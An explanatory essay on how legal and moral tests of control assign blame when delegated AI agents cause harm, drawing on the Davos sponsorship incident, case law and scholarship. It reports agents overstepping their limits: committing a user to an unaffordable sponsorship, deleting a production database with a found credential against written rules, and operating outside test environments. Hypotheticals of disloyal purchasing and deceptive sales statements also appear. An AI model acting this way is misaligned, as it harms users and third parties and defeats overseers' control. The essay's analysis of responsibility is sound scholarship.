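# Control-based tests for assigning blame when delegated AI agents cause harm

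## What it means to control a delegated AI agent

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans steps and takes actions, such as sending messages, running code or making payments, to reach a goal that someone gave it. People often give agents loose instructions, which state a goal and leave the agent to choose the means. When one of those means harms somebody, lawyers and moral philosophers usually ask who had control, and they have several tests that predate AI agents. The instrument rule treats what a person does through a tool, an animal, a program or an innocent human as that person's own act. Vicarious liability makes one person answer for another's wrong because of their relationship, such as that of employer and employee. Under command responsibility, courts convict superiors who failed to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes. To decide who authored a work, courts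 look for creative control, the degree to which a person determined the expression in it. Control means something different in each of these tests, and the differences are seldom apparent with a human employee or a simple tool but become apparent when an agent acts on a loose instruction.

### The Davos incident

Before going to bed one evening in January 2026, Sebastian Heyneman, the founder of a very small technology company in San Francisco, asked an AI agent to arrange for him to speak at the World Economic Forum in Davos, Switzerland. According to The Star's *AI agents* (2026), which reprints a New York Times report from that March, the agent searched the internet for people connected with the event, texted them, and tried to negotiate a speaking slot or at least a coffee with people Heyneman wanted to meet. It succeeded after a long exchange with a businessman in Switzerland, but it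 had also agreed to a corporate sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs (about $31,000), which Heyneman could not pay. The organisers threatened to bar him from the event, and he eventually paid nearly €4,000 just to attend.

The newspaper wrote that the agent went against Heyneman's original instructions. *Acting with AI* (Yao, 2026), a study of how tort law (the law of civil wrongs) should treat such cases, describes the agent as having gone beyond them. An agent goes against its instructions if it spends money despite an express ban, and goes beyond them if it spends money when the instructions don't mention spending. The user bears more responsibility in the second case. The newspaper published neither the instructions nor the interaction log, a timestamped record of instructions, agent steps, tool use and approvals that would settle which description is correct.

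With an ordinary chatbot, a user asks for a draft email, reads it and decides whether to send it. An agent instead works in a loop. As Yao describes the process, the user gives an instruction and the agent splits the goal into subgoals. For each subgoal, it picks and runs a tool, such as a web search or a messaging account, then evaluates the result and may revise its subgoals before repeating the loop. Heyneman's goal was a speaking slot. The subgoals appear to have been to find people with some influence over the event, start conversations and settle terms. The tool calls were searches and text messages. In one of those messages the agent accepted a price, which the organisers expected Heyneman to pay. Technically, sending that message was probably no different from the steps before it.

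An agent has a developer, which builds the model or the agent; a deployer, which puts the agent to work; and a user, who gives it the task. One party can fill all three roles, and several parties can share one. Heyneman's agent was Tasklet, from the San Francisco startup Shortwave. Tasklet's documentation, *Overview*, as it stood in November 2026, lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, xAI and open-source labs, so Shortwave probably shared the developer's role with a model company that the newspaper did not name. Heyneman was the user, and also the deployer because he set the agent to work on his own business, although Shortwave's service ran it.

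Shortwave had marketed the product on its independence. In the launch note, *Introducing Tasklet*, chief executive Lee (2025) promised that users need only describe what they want in plain English, and that the agent could work while they were away or asleep. Lee was more cautious when interviewed for the newspaper's report on the incident, advising users to let a bot draft any number of emails but prevent it from sending one without checking with them first.

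### Five things called control

In everyday speech, several parties have some control over a delivery. The driver *directs each step*, choosing the lane and the speed. The delivery company *holds a right to direct*, because it may tell the driver which road to take, even if it never does. A dispatcher who can cut the engine by radio is *able to stop the act*. The fleet manager who fitted a device capping the van's speed has *set the limits* of what the driver can do. The customer who picked the address and the hour has largely *determined the final result*, whatever happens on the road.

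In the Davos incident the five came apart as follows.

| Sense of control | Who had it |
|---|---|
| Directing each step | No human. The agent chose the contacts, wrote the messages and accepted the terms. |
| Holding a right to direct | Heyneman, who apparently used it for little more than stating the goal. |
| Being able to stop the act | Heyneman, until he fell asleep. Shortwave could presumably have halted an agent on its own service, but nothing suggests that anyone there was watching. |
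| Setting the limits | Shortwave, which decided what checks the product would have, and Heyneman, within the choices Shortwave gave him. |
| Determining the final result | Nobody alone. Heyneman picked the goal, the agent and the businessman arrived at the price, and Heyneman later paid a smaller sum. |

Yao says that in this kind of delegation, the human controls the "what" and the agent controls the "how". That is right about the first row of the table, but it leaves out the limits, where the companies behind an agent have most of their influence. On Tasklet in November 2026, users chose which tools each agent could use, and an agent that needed another tool had to ask. Controls on purchases were looser. The agent was instructed to get approval before using a saved payment card, but according to the documentation, no approval gate or spending limit enforced this, so the safeguard depended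 on the agent following the instruction.

Even an enforced limit on card payments would not have helped Heyneman, because the agent reportedly paid nothing and only promised to pay, which it could do with just a messaging tool. Lee's recommended limit, human approval before a message goes out, would have caught the sponsorship. Yao's narrower limit, confirmation before any step that is irreversible, financially material or legally consequential, would also have caught it, but only if the software recognised that a friendly text to a businessman had become a contract.

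Being able to stop an act also depends on knowing about it in time. Heyneman could have halted the agent at any moment of the night if he had been awake and reading.

### What a test of control decides

Tests of control are also used to settle different questions. Some determine who pays. Civil liability can fall on people who did nothing wrong themselves, as when an employer pays for an employee's carelessness. Others determine who is guilty of a crime, which normally requires intention, knowledge or recklessness. Others concern moral blame, which people can deserve even when they face no legal action, or credit, meaning whom to praise for a result or treat as its author. For Heyneman, the pressing question was who had to pay for the sponsorship. Nobody has suggested that it was a crime. Whether he was foolish, or Shortwave careless, is a question of blame. If the agent had won him a free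 slot, he would have given the speech, but few people would have given him credit for the negotiating.

Each of these questions needs a separate answer. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that some civil liability requires only fairly simple causal control over events, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A person can therefore have enough control to be liable for damages without having nearly enough to be criminally responsible.

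On the moral side, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) separate four kinds of responsibility that can be missing when AI causes harm. Culpability is blameworthiness for a wrong. Moral accountability is the capacity to explain one's conduct to the people it affects, and public accountability is the similar duty that officials owe to citizens. Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. An organisation may be able to explain an agent's mistake well even though nobody there deserves blame for it.

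### Matthias's responsibility gap

Philosophers tie blame to control and knowledge because blame responds to what a person chose. A driver who has a first, unforeseeable seizure at the wheel and hits a cyclist has caused an injury without choosing anything that led to it. If a doctor had warned the driver a week earlier, the driver would have chosen to drive despite the warning. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, assumed this link and argued that machines that learn would break it. On the account Matthias adopts, people are responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding their action and can freely choose among suitable alternatives.

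Matthias's argument starts with ordinary machines. A manufacturer transfers control of a machine to its operator by specifying in a manual what the machine will do. If someone burns down the house while using a candle properly, that person is responsible. If the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because explosions are not part of anyone's understanding of how to use a candle. Sometimes neither the manufacturer nor the operator has failed. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle into a hole during a sandstorm, when radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Society blames nobody for such an accident and bears the cost collectively.

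A learning machine fits neither half of the scheme, because its rules change after it leaves the factory. Matthias gives the example of a lift system that learns to adapt to the traffic in an office tower, and leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. The manufacturer might be able to prove that waiting times will fall in the long run, but could not have predicted or averted this wait. The wait is not an ordinary defect either, since a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. Software agents are a further difficulty because they act outside their maker's "observation horizon", so the maker may learn of a fault only much later. Matthias concludes that for a growing class of machine actions, nobody has enough control to be justly held responsible. Society must then either give up such machines, which Matthias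 thinks unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

The picture of a machine rewriting its own rules as it works does not quite fit Heyneman's agent, because the language models inside present-day agents generally do not retrain themselves during a task. The point about observation fits very well, because the user was asleep and, as far as anyone has reported, no one at Shortwave was following the conversation. Matthias also saw the problem with the remedy that Lee would later recommend. Discussing a system that diagnoses lung cancer in places without a senior pathologist, Matthias remarks that if every machine could have a human expert to control it, nobody would need the machine. Similarly, an agent meant to work overnight loses much of its value if it must wake its user before each message.

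### Meaningful human control

In the debate on autonomous weapons, campaigners and several governments had demanded that humans keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but they had not explained in detail what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven developed an influential account of it. They argue that having a human in the loop is not enough, because a person who presses a button by reflex whenever a light goes on is in the loop but controls very little. The 2025 paper *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* makes the same point about supervisors whose systems run at a pace and scale far beyond human capabilities.

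Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven build on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that people are responsible for an action when it comes from a decision process that responds to reasons and is their own. Someone with severe agoraphobia may see every reason to go out and help a stranger and still be unable to go, so the process does not respond to reasons. Someone who has been brainwashed may respond to reasons, but through a process that somebody else put there. When an autonomous system is part of the process by which humans act, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply the same two requirements to the human and the system together, as the conditions of tracking and tracing.

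*Tracking* means that the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the humans behind it and to the relevant facts around it. The test is counterfactual and comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. For example, a system tracks whether children are present at a military target when it would register them if they were there and would not register them if they were absent. A good record does not prove that a system tracks the relevant facts. One image classifier told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but it did so by detecting snow in the background, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. Likewise, a system tracks the humans' reasons when it would have acted differently if those reasons had been different.

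Heyneman could not afford the sponsorship, which was a strong reason against it. One can test whether the agent tracked that reason by asking whether it would have struck a different deal for a founder with plenty of money. Nothing in the reported facts suggests it would have, so the agent probably fails this condition. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* contrasts tracking with control as engineers usually understand it, a causal relation between a controller and a machine. Tracking is a fact about the agent's behavior, not about any particular person, so it has no row in the table above.

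*Tracing* means that the system's actions lead back to a proper moral understanding on the part of at least one person who designs or uses it. An example is the drunk driver, who lacks control at the moment of the crash but had it when deciding to drink. Tracing can also place responsibility on someone other than the operator. A pilot should check before a flight that the aircraft's systems will allow the right response in an emergency, but relies on engineers and inspectors for much of that check. If they failed, the responsibility may be theirs. The Davos agent does better on this condition, because Heyneman knew that he was leaving a negotiation to software and Shortwave had designed its product for unattended work. It is harder to say whether either of them understood the risk well enough.

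This only partly answers Matthias. Tracking and tracing are requirements for designers. If developers built only systems that met them, somebody could fairly answer for each system's actions, and the responsibility gap might never arise. But the conditions help much less once a system that fails them has caused harm. Finding that Heyneman's agent was outside meaningful human control does not settle who should pay the organisers. The account also leaves open whose reasons a system must track. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that these may be the reasons of a designer or a legislator as well as those of the operator, and these people may want different things.

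### Too many responsible people?

A more direct objection to Matthias is that many people are responsible for harm by AI, where Matthias sees none, because of decisions they made before the harmful step. The manufacturer decided to sell a lift that learns, and the owner of the tower decided to install it. Shortwave decided to offer an agent that could send messages unattended, and Heyneman decided to let one negotiate while he slept. Each had full control over that decision, and each knew or could have found out that such systems make mistakes. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give a comparison when explaining Fischer and Ravizza. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin cannot predict how it will land, but still has to answer for the result because they chose to rely on the coin.

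Matthias replies in a footnote that a statistic such as "97% of elevators operate within 1% of their optimal performance" does not rule out errors, so it does not help with the question of responsibility. This seems to dismiss statistical knowledge too quickly.

Recklessness and negligence consist largely of ignoring odds like these. A speeding driver is at fault even without knowing which pedestrian will step into the road, or whether any will. Matthias allows in another footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without properly advertising their dangers, which concedes a good part of the objection.

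Some of the problem remains, because being responsible for taking a risk is less serious than being responsible for the harm. Suppose that an agent with sensible limits, a careful developer and an attentive user still publishes a lie about a stranger. A human who knowingly wrote the same lie would be fully to blame, but here several people only took small, reasonable risks. Yao raises a related difficulty for civil law: if courts treat AI mistakes as generally foreseeable, that may establish that somebody owed a duty of care, but it does not divide the fault among a user, a developer and a deployer. Gaps are probably rarer than Matthias thought, and they depend on the kind of liability at issue. A careless earlier decision is often enough for damages, but usually not for a crime that requires intention.

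### Accountability gaps and misplaced blame

An *accountability gap* is a harm for which a test leaves no one answerable, although someone would be if a human delegate had done the same thing. The loss of the Mars vehicle in the sandstorm is not such a gap, and so not a failure of the test, because no one would be answerable if a blameless human guide had lost it in the same conditions. But if a human assistant had promised 24,000 francs in Heyneman's name, the organisers or Heyneman could have held someone answerable, even if only the assistant. The agent has no money or legal standing of its own, so a test that excuses Heyneman and the companies as well leaves a gap.

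*Misplaced blame* is the opposite failure, in which a test makes someone answerable who could not have prevented the harm. Matthias also wanted to avoid this, and to close the gap without "the injustice of holding men responsible" for machines they could not sufficiently control. An employee who must approve an agent's actions faster than anyone could read them is an obvious candidate for misplaced blame. The failure is more serious when a person is convicted of a crime than when a company has to pay for a harm it could not prevent, because the company can insure itself and raise its prices.

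Reducing gaps in responsibility tends to increase misplaced blame, and vice versa. If users were responsible for everything their agents did, there would be few gaps but much misplaced blame. If people were responsible only when they had foreseen the exact step that caused the harm, innocent people would be protected, but Heyneman's organisers, like most people harmed by an agent's mistakes, would have no one to hold responsible.

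## The instrument rule in civil law: the agent's act as the user's own

The simplest way to give the Davos organisers someone to hold responsible is to treat Heyneman as having made the promise himself, as the instrument rule does. Under this rule, a program is not a legal person, so it cannot hold rights or owe duties. It also cannot be an agent in the legal sense, because an agent must be a person who acts on behalf of another (the principal) and under the principal's control. With no agent between the user and the deal, whatever the program does is the user's own act, much as writing a letter with a pen is the act of the writer.

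Seng and Tan (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence and Agents*, defend this reasoning at length and call it the instrumentality principle. They were answering scholars, chiefly Samir Chopra and Laurence White, who want the law to recognise software as a legal agent so that its deals bind its user. Seng and Tan think this recognition is unnecessary because the deals are already the user's own.

### The dog and the beer

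The main American authority is the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of case law that the American Law Institute publishes and courts often follow. In comment e to section 1.04, the drafters limit agency to persons, which excludes animals and inanimate objects. Their example is a dog whose owner has trained it to fetch beer from a neighbourhood shop, on the understanding that the owner pays later. If the dog fetches beer one day without being told to, the owner still owes for it, because the owner has bought the beer by means of the dog, which is not an agent.

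Another comment, to section 3.05, discusses a parent who lets a child buy things online. The child can be the parent's agent despite being too young to make their own contracts, but the computer cannot be an agent because it is not a person.

The distinction between an agent and a tool matters in practice because agency law limits what an agent can do to its principal. In *AI Agents and the Law*, Riedl and Desai (2025) give the example of a person told to send a document overnight for at most $100, who spends $150. That person has exceeded their authority and may have to pay the extra $50. If software overspends in the same way, the user has nobody to recover the $50 from, except perhaps the company that made it.

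The difference would be much larger for Heyneman. If a human assistant had promised the 24,000 francs without authority, and Heyneman had done nothing to make the organisers think the assistant had it, Heyneman could have refused to pay. The organisers could then have sued the assistant for claiming that authority. The instrument rule removes both options, so in this respect it is harsher on users than agency law.

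### The rule in electronic commerce law

Legislators wrote the same idea into the law of electronic contracts. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a model statute from 1999 that nearly every US state has adopted. Section 2 defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a human reviewing what it does. The drafters explained in their comments that such a program is only a tool, and that whoever uses it is responsible for the results because "the tool has no independent volition of its own". Section 14 covers contracts that machines conclude. According to its comments, the necessary intention comes from the programming and use of the machine, so it would not matter that Heyneman was asleep.

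Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts rests on the same assumption. The secretariat of UNCITRAL, the UN's trade law commission, explained that an automatic message should count as "originating" from the legal entity on whose behalf the system runs. It also warned against reading the article as giving computers rights or duties. UNCITRAL's Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) expressly attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

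### From gas meters to trading software

Courts had reached these results for decades without much theory. Seng and Tan start with a 1933 US case, *McCaughn v American Meter Co.*, about a device that released gas when a customer put in a coin. The court found a sale even though no human took part on the seller's side. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking* (1971), the English Court of Appeal held that a garage owner made a contract with a driver through the ticket machine at the entrance. The owners of these machines had set the terms in advance.

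Cases where the agent makes an error are harder. In *Chwee Kin Keong v Digilandmall.com*, a 2004 Singapore case, a shop's website automatically accepted orders for laser printers at prices that were far too low. The court found that the website had concluded contracts for the shop, but released the shop from them because of the pricing mistake. Heyneman could try a similar argument if the organisers realised or should have realised that the sponsorship offer was a mistake.

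*Quoine v B2C2* (2020) comes closest to AI agents. After a fault on Quoine's platform, B2C2's trading software bought cryptocurrency there at badly wrong exchange rates, and Quoine reversed the trades. The Singapore Court of Appeal held that B2C2 could keep what it had bought, although one judge disagreed about the effect of the mistake. Seng and Tan draw the broad lesson that people who know what they are doing can choose to be bound by an automated process, even when they don't yet know all the details of the agreements it will produce.

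That lesson partly applies to Heyneman, but the software in Quoine was deterministic and did only what its programmer had written, so the judges could decide what B2C2 knew by asking what the programmer had known. That question is less useful for Heyneman's agent, because nobody had programmed it with a price for a sponsorship in Davos.

### False statements by a company's AI

In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had misinformed a passenger about discounts for bereaved travellers. Air Canada argued that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (quoted in Schneier 2026, *AI and Liability*). A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this. As the law firm FKKS summarises the reasoning, a company is responsible for the information on its website, whether it comes from a static page or a chatbot. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation,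 the tribunal also had to find that Air Canada had failed to take reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, which it did.

The Munich Regional Court went further in LG München I (2026), a judgment dated 28 May. Two publishers complained about Google's AI Overviews, the machine-written summaries that appear with search results. According to the publishers, a search in January for their name together with the German word for a scam produced a text linking them to fraud and subscription traps. The information came from reports about other companies. Google argued that its search engine automatically displayed other people's information, so it could be liable only after being alerted to an obvious violation. The court held Google directly liable and banned it from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each breach.

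According to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich*, the judges gave three grounds: the overviews are in Google's own words, they contained claims that appeared in none of the sources, and treating them like search results would leave the victims of such falsehoods with no remedy. The third ground is more an argument for closing an accountability gap than about tools or authorship, and it would apply equally well to a program that everyone agreed was autonomous.

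The ruling is narrower than some headlines suggested. It is an interim injunction, which Google was planning to appeal (So, 2026, *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling*), and it awarded no damages. German courts can order a company to stop infringing someone's rights without finding it at fault, but damages normally require intention or negligence.

Four days later, a Berlin court took a different view of AI search summaries and dismissed trademark and unfair competition claims. It reasoned that users understand the summaries as drawn from other people's websites and that the operator only provides the technical framework. Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), a law firm's commentary, finds this reasoning closer to how AI search works in practice. The two results are compatible, since a text could be Google's own statement without being its own advertising,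 but the courts disagree about who users think is speaking.

### Programs that devise their own instructions

Seng and Tan based their defence on the premise that software had no true autonomy. In their view, a program can surprise people while acting within limits that humans set. Their examples are the first Ariane 5 rocket, which veered off course 37 seconds after launch because of a simple software bug, and a move by AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, which commentators first took for a mistake and later called brilliant.

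AlphaGo is a less reassuring example than they suggest. Each of its moves, however original, had to be legal in Go. An agent with a messaging account can write anything to anyone, so knowing that it stays within its parameters tells us very little about what it will do.

Seng and Tan would reconsider their position if somebody built "Strong AI", which they describe both as the ability to solve an arbitrarily wide variety of tasks, including novel ones, and as subjective experience. Agents have moved a long way towards that ability since 2021, and Heyneman's agent did research, correspondence and negotiation from a single request. There is no accepted test for subjective experience. If a rule depended on either definition, judges would have to settle what AI is before they could decide who pays for a sponsorship.

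In 1999, UETA's drafters wrote that during the Act's useful life, programs might come to act "autonomously, and not just automatically", learning from experience and even devising new instructions for themselves. If so, they said, courts could interpret the definition of an electronic agent to take account of these abilities. They did not say whether such a program would still be a tool.

The dog example suggests a better defence than the one Seng and Tan rely on. A dog has a will of its own, but the Restatement's drafters still treated it as an instrument because its owner had chosen to use it for shopping and it could not owe anyone money. Both points apply to an AI agent, however independent it becomes. Schneier adds that if companies could blame their software, they would have a reason to replace human writers, lawyers and doctors with AI just to escape liability for mistakes. California's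 legislature has acted on a similar concern. FKKS reports that, under a statute that took effect in January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system cannot plead that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

Still, the owner had trained the dog for exactly this errand. The drafters did not consider a dog that brings back the wrong item, which is closer to what happens when an AI agent acts on a loose instruction. Riedl and Desai call this the "errant tool problem", and one of their examples is a shopping bot that paid $31.43 for a dozen eggs.

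For contracts, the rule probably still applies. The shop cannot see what the user told the agent, while the user chose to let it buy things and could have set a price limit. It is therefore fairer for the user than the shop to bear the cost of that choice. This argument gets weaker as the means the agent chooses move further from its task. Someone who asks an agent to buy eggs accepts some risk that it will overpay for them, but not the risk that it will sign a contract to buy a farm.

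Agency law already has the concepts to draw this line. FKKS expects American courts to ask what the user authorised and what the other side could reasonably believe the user had authorised, even though the software is not a legal person. Courts that did this would treat the agent as a tool in deciding who made the contract, and as something like an employee in deciding how far the contract binds. This approach is more complicated than the instrument rule, but it would protect users from the most extreme surprises.

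### Wrongs that require fault

The rule works well for contracts because contract law depends mostly on appearances. A court asks what each side's words and conduct would have meant to a reasonable person on the other side. Once the agent's messages count as the user's, little remains to prove. Many civil wrongs also require a particular state of mind. Deceit, for example, requires that someone knew a statement was false or did not care whether it was true.

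Suppose an AI agent selling its user's van tells a buyer that the van has never been in an accident. The user knows about a crash but doesn't know the agent said this. Under the instrument rule, the statement is the user's. But the user did not intend to mislead anyone, and the software cannot supply the intention because the rule treats it as having no legally recognised mind. The buyer may be able to cancel the sale, but a claim for deceit would be difficult. If a human salesperson had knowingly told the same lie, the buyer could have sued the salesperson for deceit.

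Seng and Tan answer that users are liable in negligence for their own lack of care in selecting, testing, operating and monitoring the agent. They do not think the difficulty of proving this is a serious obstacle. Courts can set a standard of care before an industry has one, and can order defendants to disclose how their software works. In some cases, courts can also infer carelessness from the accident itself, leaving the party that holds the evidence to rebut it.

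Relying on negligence is sensible, but it largely gives up the instrument rule, which treats the agent's act as the user's own. If a user's agent wipes a client's files, a negligence claim depends on what the user did before and during the task, and the deletion is only how the user's carelessness caused harm. A user who chose a reputable agent, limited its access and checked its work may owe the client nothing. If a careless human employee had wiped the files, the client could have sued the employee and usually the employer too, however careful the employer had been.

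Seng and Tan reply that a claimant must prove fault either way. That is true, but whose fault the claimant must prove differs. When a human employee makes the deletion, the client has to show that the employee was careless, which is often obvious from the deletion itself. When an AI agent makes it, the client has to show that the agent's user was careless, and the user may not have been.

They also point to duties that a person cannot discharge by delegating. A school, for instance, may have to ensure that its pupils receive proper care, whoever provides it. Such duties would close the gap for vulnerable people in someone's charge, but not for most people who deal with an agent over the internet.

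### Whose instrument is it?

There was no doubt whose dog it was, but with AI, even a simple search raises the question of whose instrument the program is. A person who types a query into Google uses the program in the ordinary sense of the word, yet nobody suggested that this person had defamed the Munich publishers. The court treated the overview as Google's own and noted that Google's autocomplete had suggested the damaging search.

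Chopra and White object that the instrument rule would make the user of a program that bids on eBay primarily liable for three kinds of error. These are specification errors, in which the user gives the program the wrong rules; induction errors, in which the program makes a contract that the user objects to; and malfunction errors, in which faulty software or hardware defeats the user's rules. Seng and Tan reply that several programs operate on eBay, and that each is the instrument of a different party. A bidder who enters the wrong maximum price bears the resulting loss, as does a seller who describes an item wrongly. eBay bears the loss from malfunctions because it built and runs the whole system.

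This works on eBay because a bidder gives the software an exact number, so anyone can check whether the software obeyed it. A loose instruction can't be checked this way. Heyneman's sponsorship could be a specification error, because he apparently set no budget, or an induction error, because he objected to the contract. It could also be a malfunction, if a competent agent would have understood that a very small company does not spend 24,000 francs on a speaking slot. Whether Heyneman or Shortwave pays depends on which of these labels applies, and the instrument rule gives no guidance on choosing one.

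The same uncertainty appears in a dispute over Comet, a shopping agent from the AI company Perplexity that logs in to its users' Amazon accounts and buys things for them. If Comet is the users' instrument, its visits are their own, which Amazon permits. But in March 2026 a US federal court granted Amazon a preliminary injunction. FKKS reports that the judge reasoned that Comet had entered "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". On that reasoning, Comet's visits are Perplexity's as well as the user's, and Amazon may keep Perplexity out. The case is now on appeal.

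An agent can also serve its maker at its user's expense. Riedl and Desai imagine one that finds an item for $425 from one seller and $450 from another, and pays $450 because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The purchase binds the user, who had asked for a price below $500. Yet the agent chose the seller for the company's benefit, and a human agent who did this would have breached a duty of loyalty.

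### Washington's view of agents as tools

A 2026 US executive order describes agents in similar terms. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Section 4, as printed in the Federal Register, directs the Attorney General to prioritise prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into or damage computers, including by "employing AI agents to unlawfully access data or information". The section does not call agents tools, but its wording treats the person who employs the agent as the criminal. It sets priorities for enforcing existing law and leaves open how that law applies to a user whose agent breaks in without being asked.

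Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, was more explicit at a Reuters event on 25 September. He said that when someone tells a tool to do something and it does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Zweifel-Keegan calls this the administration's clearest message yet on liability for autonomous agents in *The FTC says your company's agents are your problem*. According to Brinsa (2026) in *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi*, Ferguson also said that when AI companies had claimed a system escaped human control, the audit trails later showed that it had followed its instructions.

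Hard cases arise when that is not so. Brinsa describes one from April 2026, in which a coding agent at PocketOS, a small software company, deleted the company's production database in about nine seconds. Nobody had told the agent to do this, and it broke written safety rules, using a credential it had found in an unrelated file.

Ferguson's remarks are also not law, as Brinsa points out, and he did not say who holds the tool. In 2024 he opposed the FTC's action against Rytr, an AI writing service, arguing that a provider is not liable merely because customers could use its product to deceive. That view places responsibility on the customer. But by the end of September 2026 the FTC was formally investigating two model developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, over incidents in which agents had operated outside their test environments.

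The week news of the investigation broke, the law professor Paul Ohm told a Senate subcommittee that American hacking laws, both civil and criminal, are poorly suited to AI agents. Ohm agreed that agents do not act independently of the people who create them. But the main federal statute applies to a person who "intentionally" accesses a computer, and someone who asks an agent for a speaking slot does not intend to access anyone's computer, even if the agent does so to get the slot.

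## The instrument rule in criminal law: acting through an innocent agent

Criminal law has its own instrument rule, called innocent agency. Someone who uses an innocent person to commit a crime is the perpetrator, not merely a helper. "Agent" here means the human being the criminal uses. A thief who sends a six-year-old through a window commits the burglary, and a smuggler who hides cocaine in an unsuspecting courier's parcel commits the smuggling. Courts don't need the doctrine when the criminal uses an animal, because someone who trains a monkey to take wallets has stolen the wallets directly.

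In the classic English case, *Saunders and Archer* (1570s), a husband gave his wife a poisoned apple. She did not know it was poisoned and passed it to their child, who died. The court convicted the husband of murdering the child. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) discusses this case alongside *Cogan and Leak* (1970s), in which a husband who knew that his wife did not consent to sex led a drunken friend to believe that she did. The Court of Appeal quashed the friend's conviction because of that belief, but upheld the husband's.

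Saunders intended to kill his wife, and the court applied that intention to a different victim and to somebody else's act. Innocent agency allows a court to combine one person's intention with another's act, but it does not help when nobody had the intention, which is the usual difficulty with an AI agent acting on a loose instruction.

### Control over the crime

Innocent agency also fits badly when the person who carries out the crime is guilty too. An official who orders a massacre from a desk does not act through innocent people, but calling the official a "helper" seems wrong. In 1963 the German legal scholar Claus Roxin proposed that the perpetrators of a crime are the people who control whether and how it happens. They can do this by committing the act themselves, by dominating the will of whoever commits it, or by performing an essential part of a shared plan. Roxin thought a leader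 could dominate others through an organisation, as well as through threats or deception, because the leader can count on another subordinate to carry out the order if one refuses.

Article 25(3)(a) of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court (ICC), covers anyone who commits a crime alone, jointly, or "through another person, regardless of whether that other person is criminally responsible". The court has relied on Roxin's theory to interpret the article since 2007, although the article does not mention control and some of the court's judges have objected.

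In 2012, the ICC issued its first conviction, finding the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga guilty as a joint perpetrator of recruiting children under 15 and using them in fighting. According to Coco (2026), in *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law*, joint perpetration requires a common plan that is virtually certain to result in a crime, and a contribution by the defendant so essential that the plan would collapse without it. The defendant must also know that both conditions are met.

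In the case of Germain Katanga, another Congolese commander, pre-trial judges accepted in 2008 that a leader could commit crimes through an organisation whose members obeyed almost automatically. In 2014 the trial judges found, by a majority, that the prosecution had not proved Katanga had that much control over the militia that attacked the village of Bogoro, and convicted him only as an accessory.

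An AI agent resembles the replaceable subordinate in Roxin's organisation because it usually obeys, and a user whose agent refuses can open a new session and try again. But Roxin's leader has decided that the crime will happen and needs the organisation only to carry it out, while a user who gives a loose instruction sets the agent to work without deciding that a crime will happen.

Coco's simpler objection is that an AI system is not a person, so the words "through another person" do not fit software. Coco considers the system literally an instrument, so whoever uses it to commit a crime commits that crime directly. Coco gives the example of a cyberwarfare specialist who corrupts the training data of an enemy's targeting system so that it strikes hospitals, and considers this much the same as pulling a trigger. Coco adds that it matters little whether the crime is classed as committed directly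 or through another person, since the human is a perpetrator either way.

The mental element matters far more. Coco also imagines a general who deploys an autonomous weapon despite knowing that it has mistaken civilians for fighters before, and it then destroys a school. The ICC's default standard is intent and knowledge, so the general would have to mean to cause the deaths or be aware that they would occur in the ordinary course of events. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for the war crime of attacking civilians, and under that standard the general could be guilty. (Command responsibility is a separate rule.)

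### Hallevy's three models

The ICC tries only a few very grave crimes. For ordinary offences, *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (Hallevy, 2010) is the usual starting point. It proposes three models of liability.

Hallevy's *perpetration through another* model applies innocent agency to machines. It requires that the programmer or the user intended the offence. One example is a programmer who writes software that makes a factory robot burn down the factory at night. Hallevy does not think this model fits a system that decides by itself to commit an offence.

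*Natural and probable consequence* applies to people who worked closely with the system but planned no such offence. It requires that a reasonable programmer or user would have foreseen the offence as a likely result. Hallevy imagines a security program designed to detect threats from the internet. The program determines that the best method is to enter websites it classifies as dangerous and destroy software there. Its programmer would be guilty of an offence of negligence if the law has one for that kind of harm.

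Hallevy is stricter with someone who planned one crime and whose system commits another, holding them liable for the additional crime as if they had intended it. English courts used to treat human accomplices similarly, convicting them of a further crime they had foreseen as possible. Krook applies this older test to AI agents, but it is no longer good law in England because the UK Supreme Court held in *R v Jogee* (2016) that foresight is only evidence of intention.

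Under *direct liability*, a machine is guilty if it performs the act and has the mental element, without any human having to be at fault. Any human's liability is additional. Hallevy defines the mental element in minimal terms: knowledge is receiving and understanding factual data, and intention is having a purpose. In the preface to a later book, he wrote that perhaps machines should not face criminal liability yet, but that this "odd consequence" is inevitable unless lawmakers change the basic definitions of criminal law.

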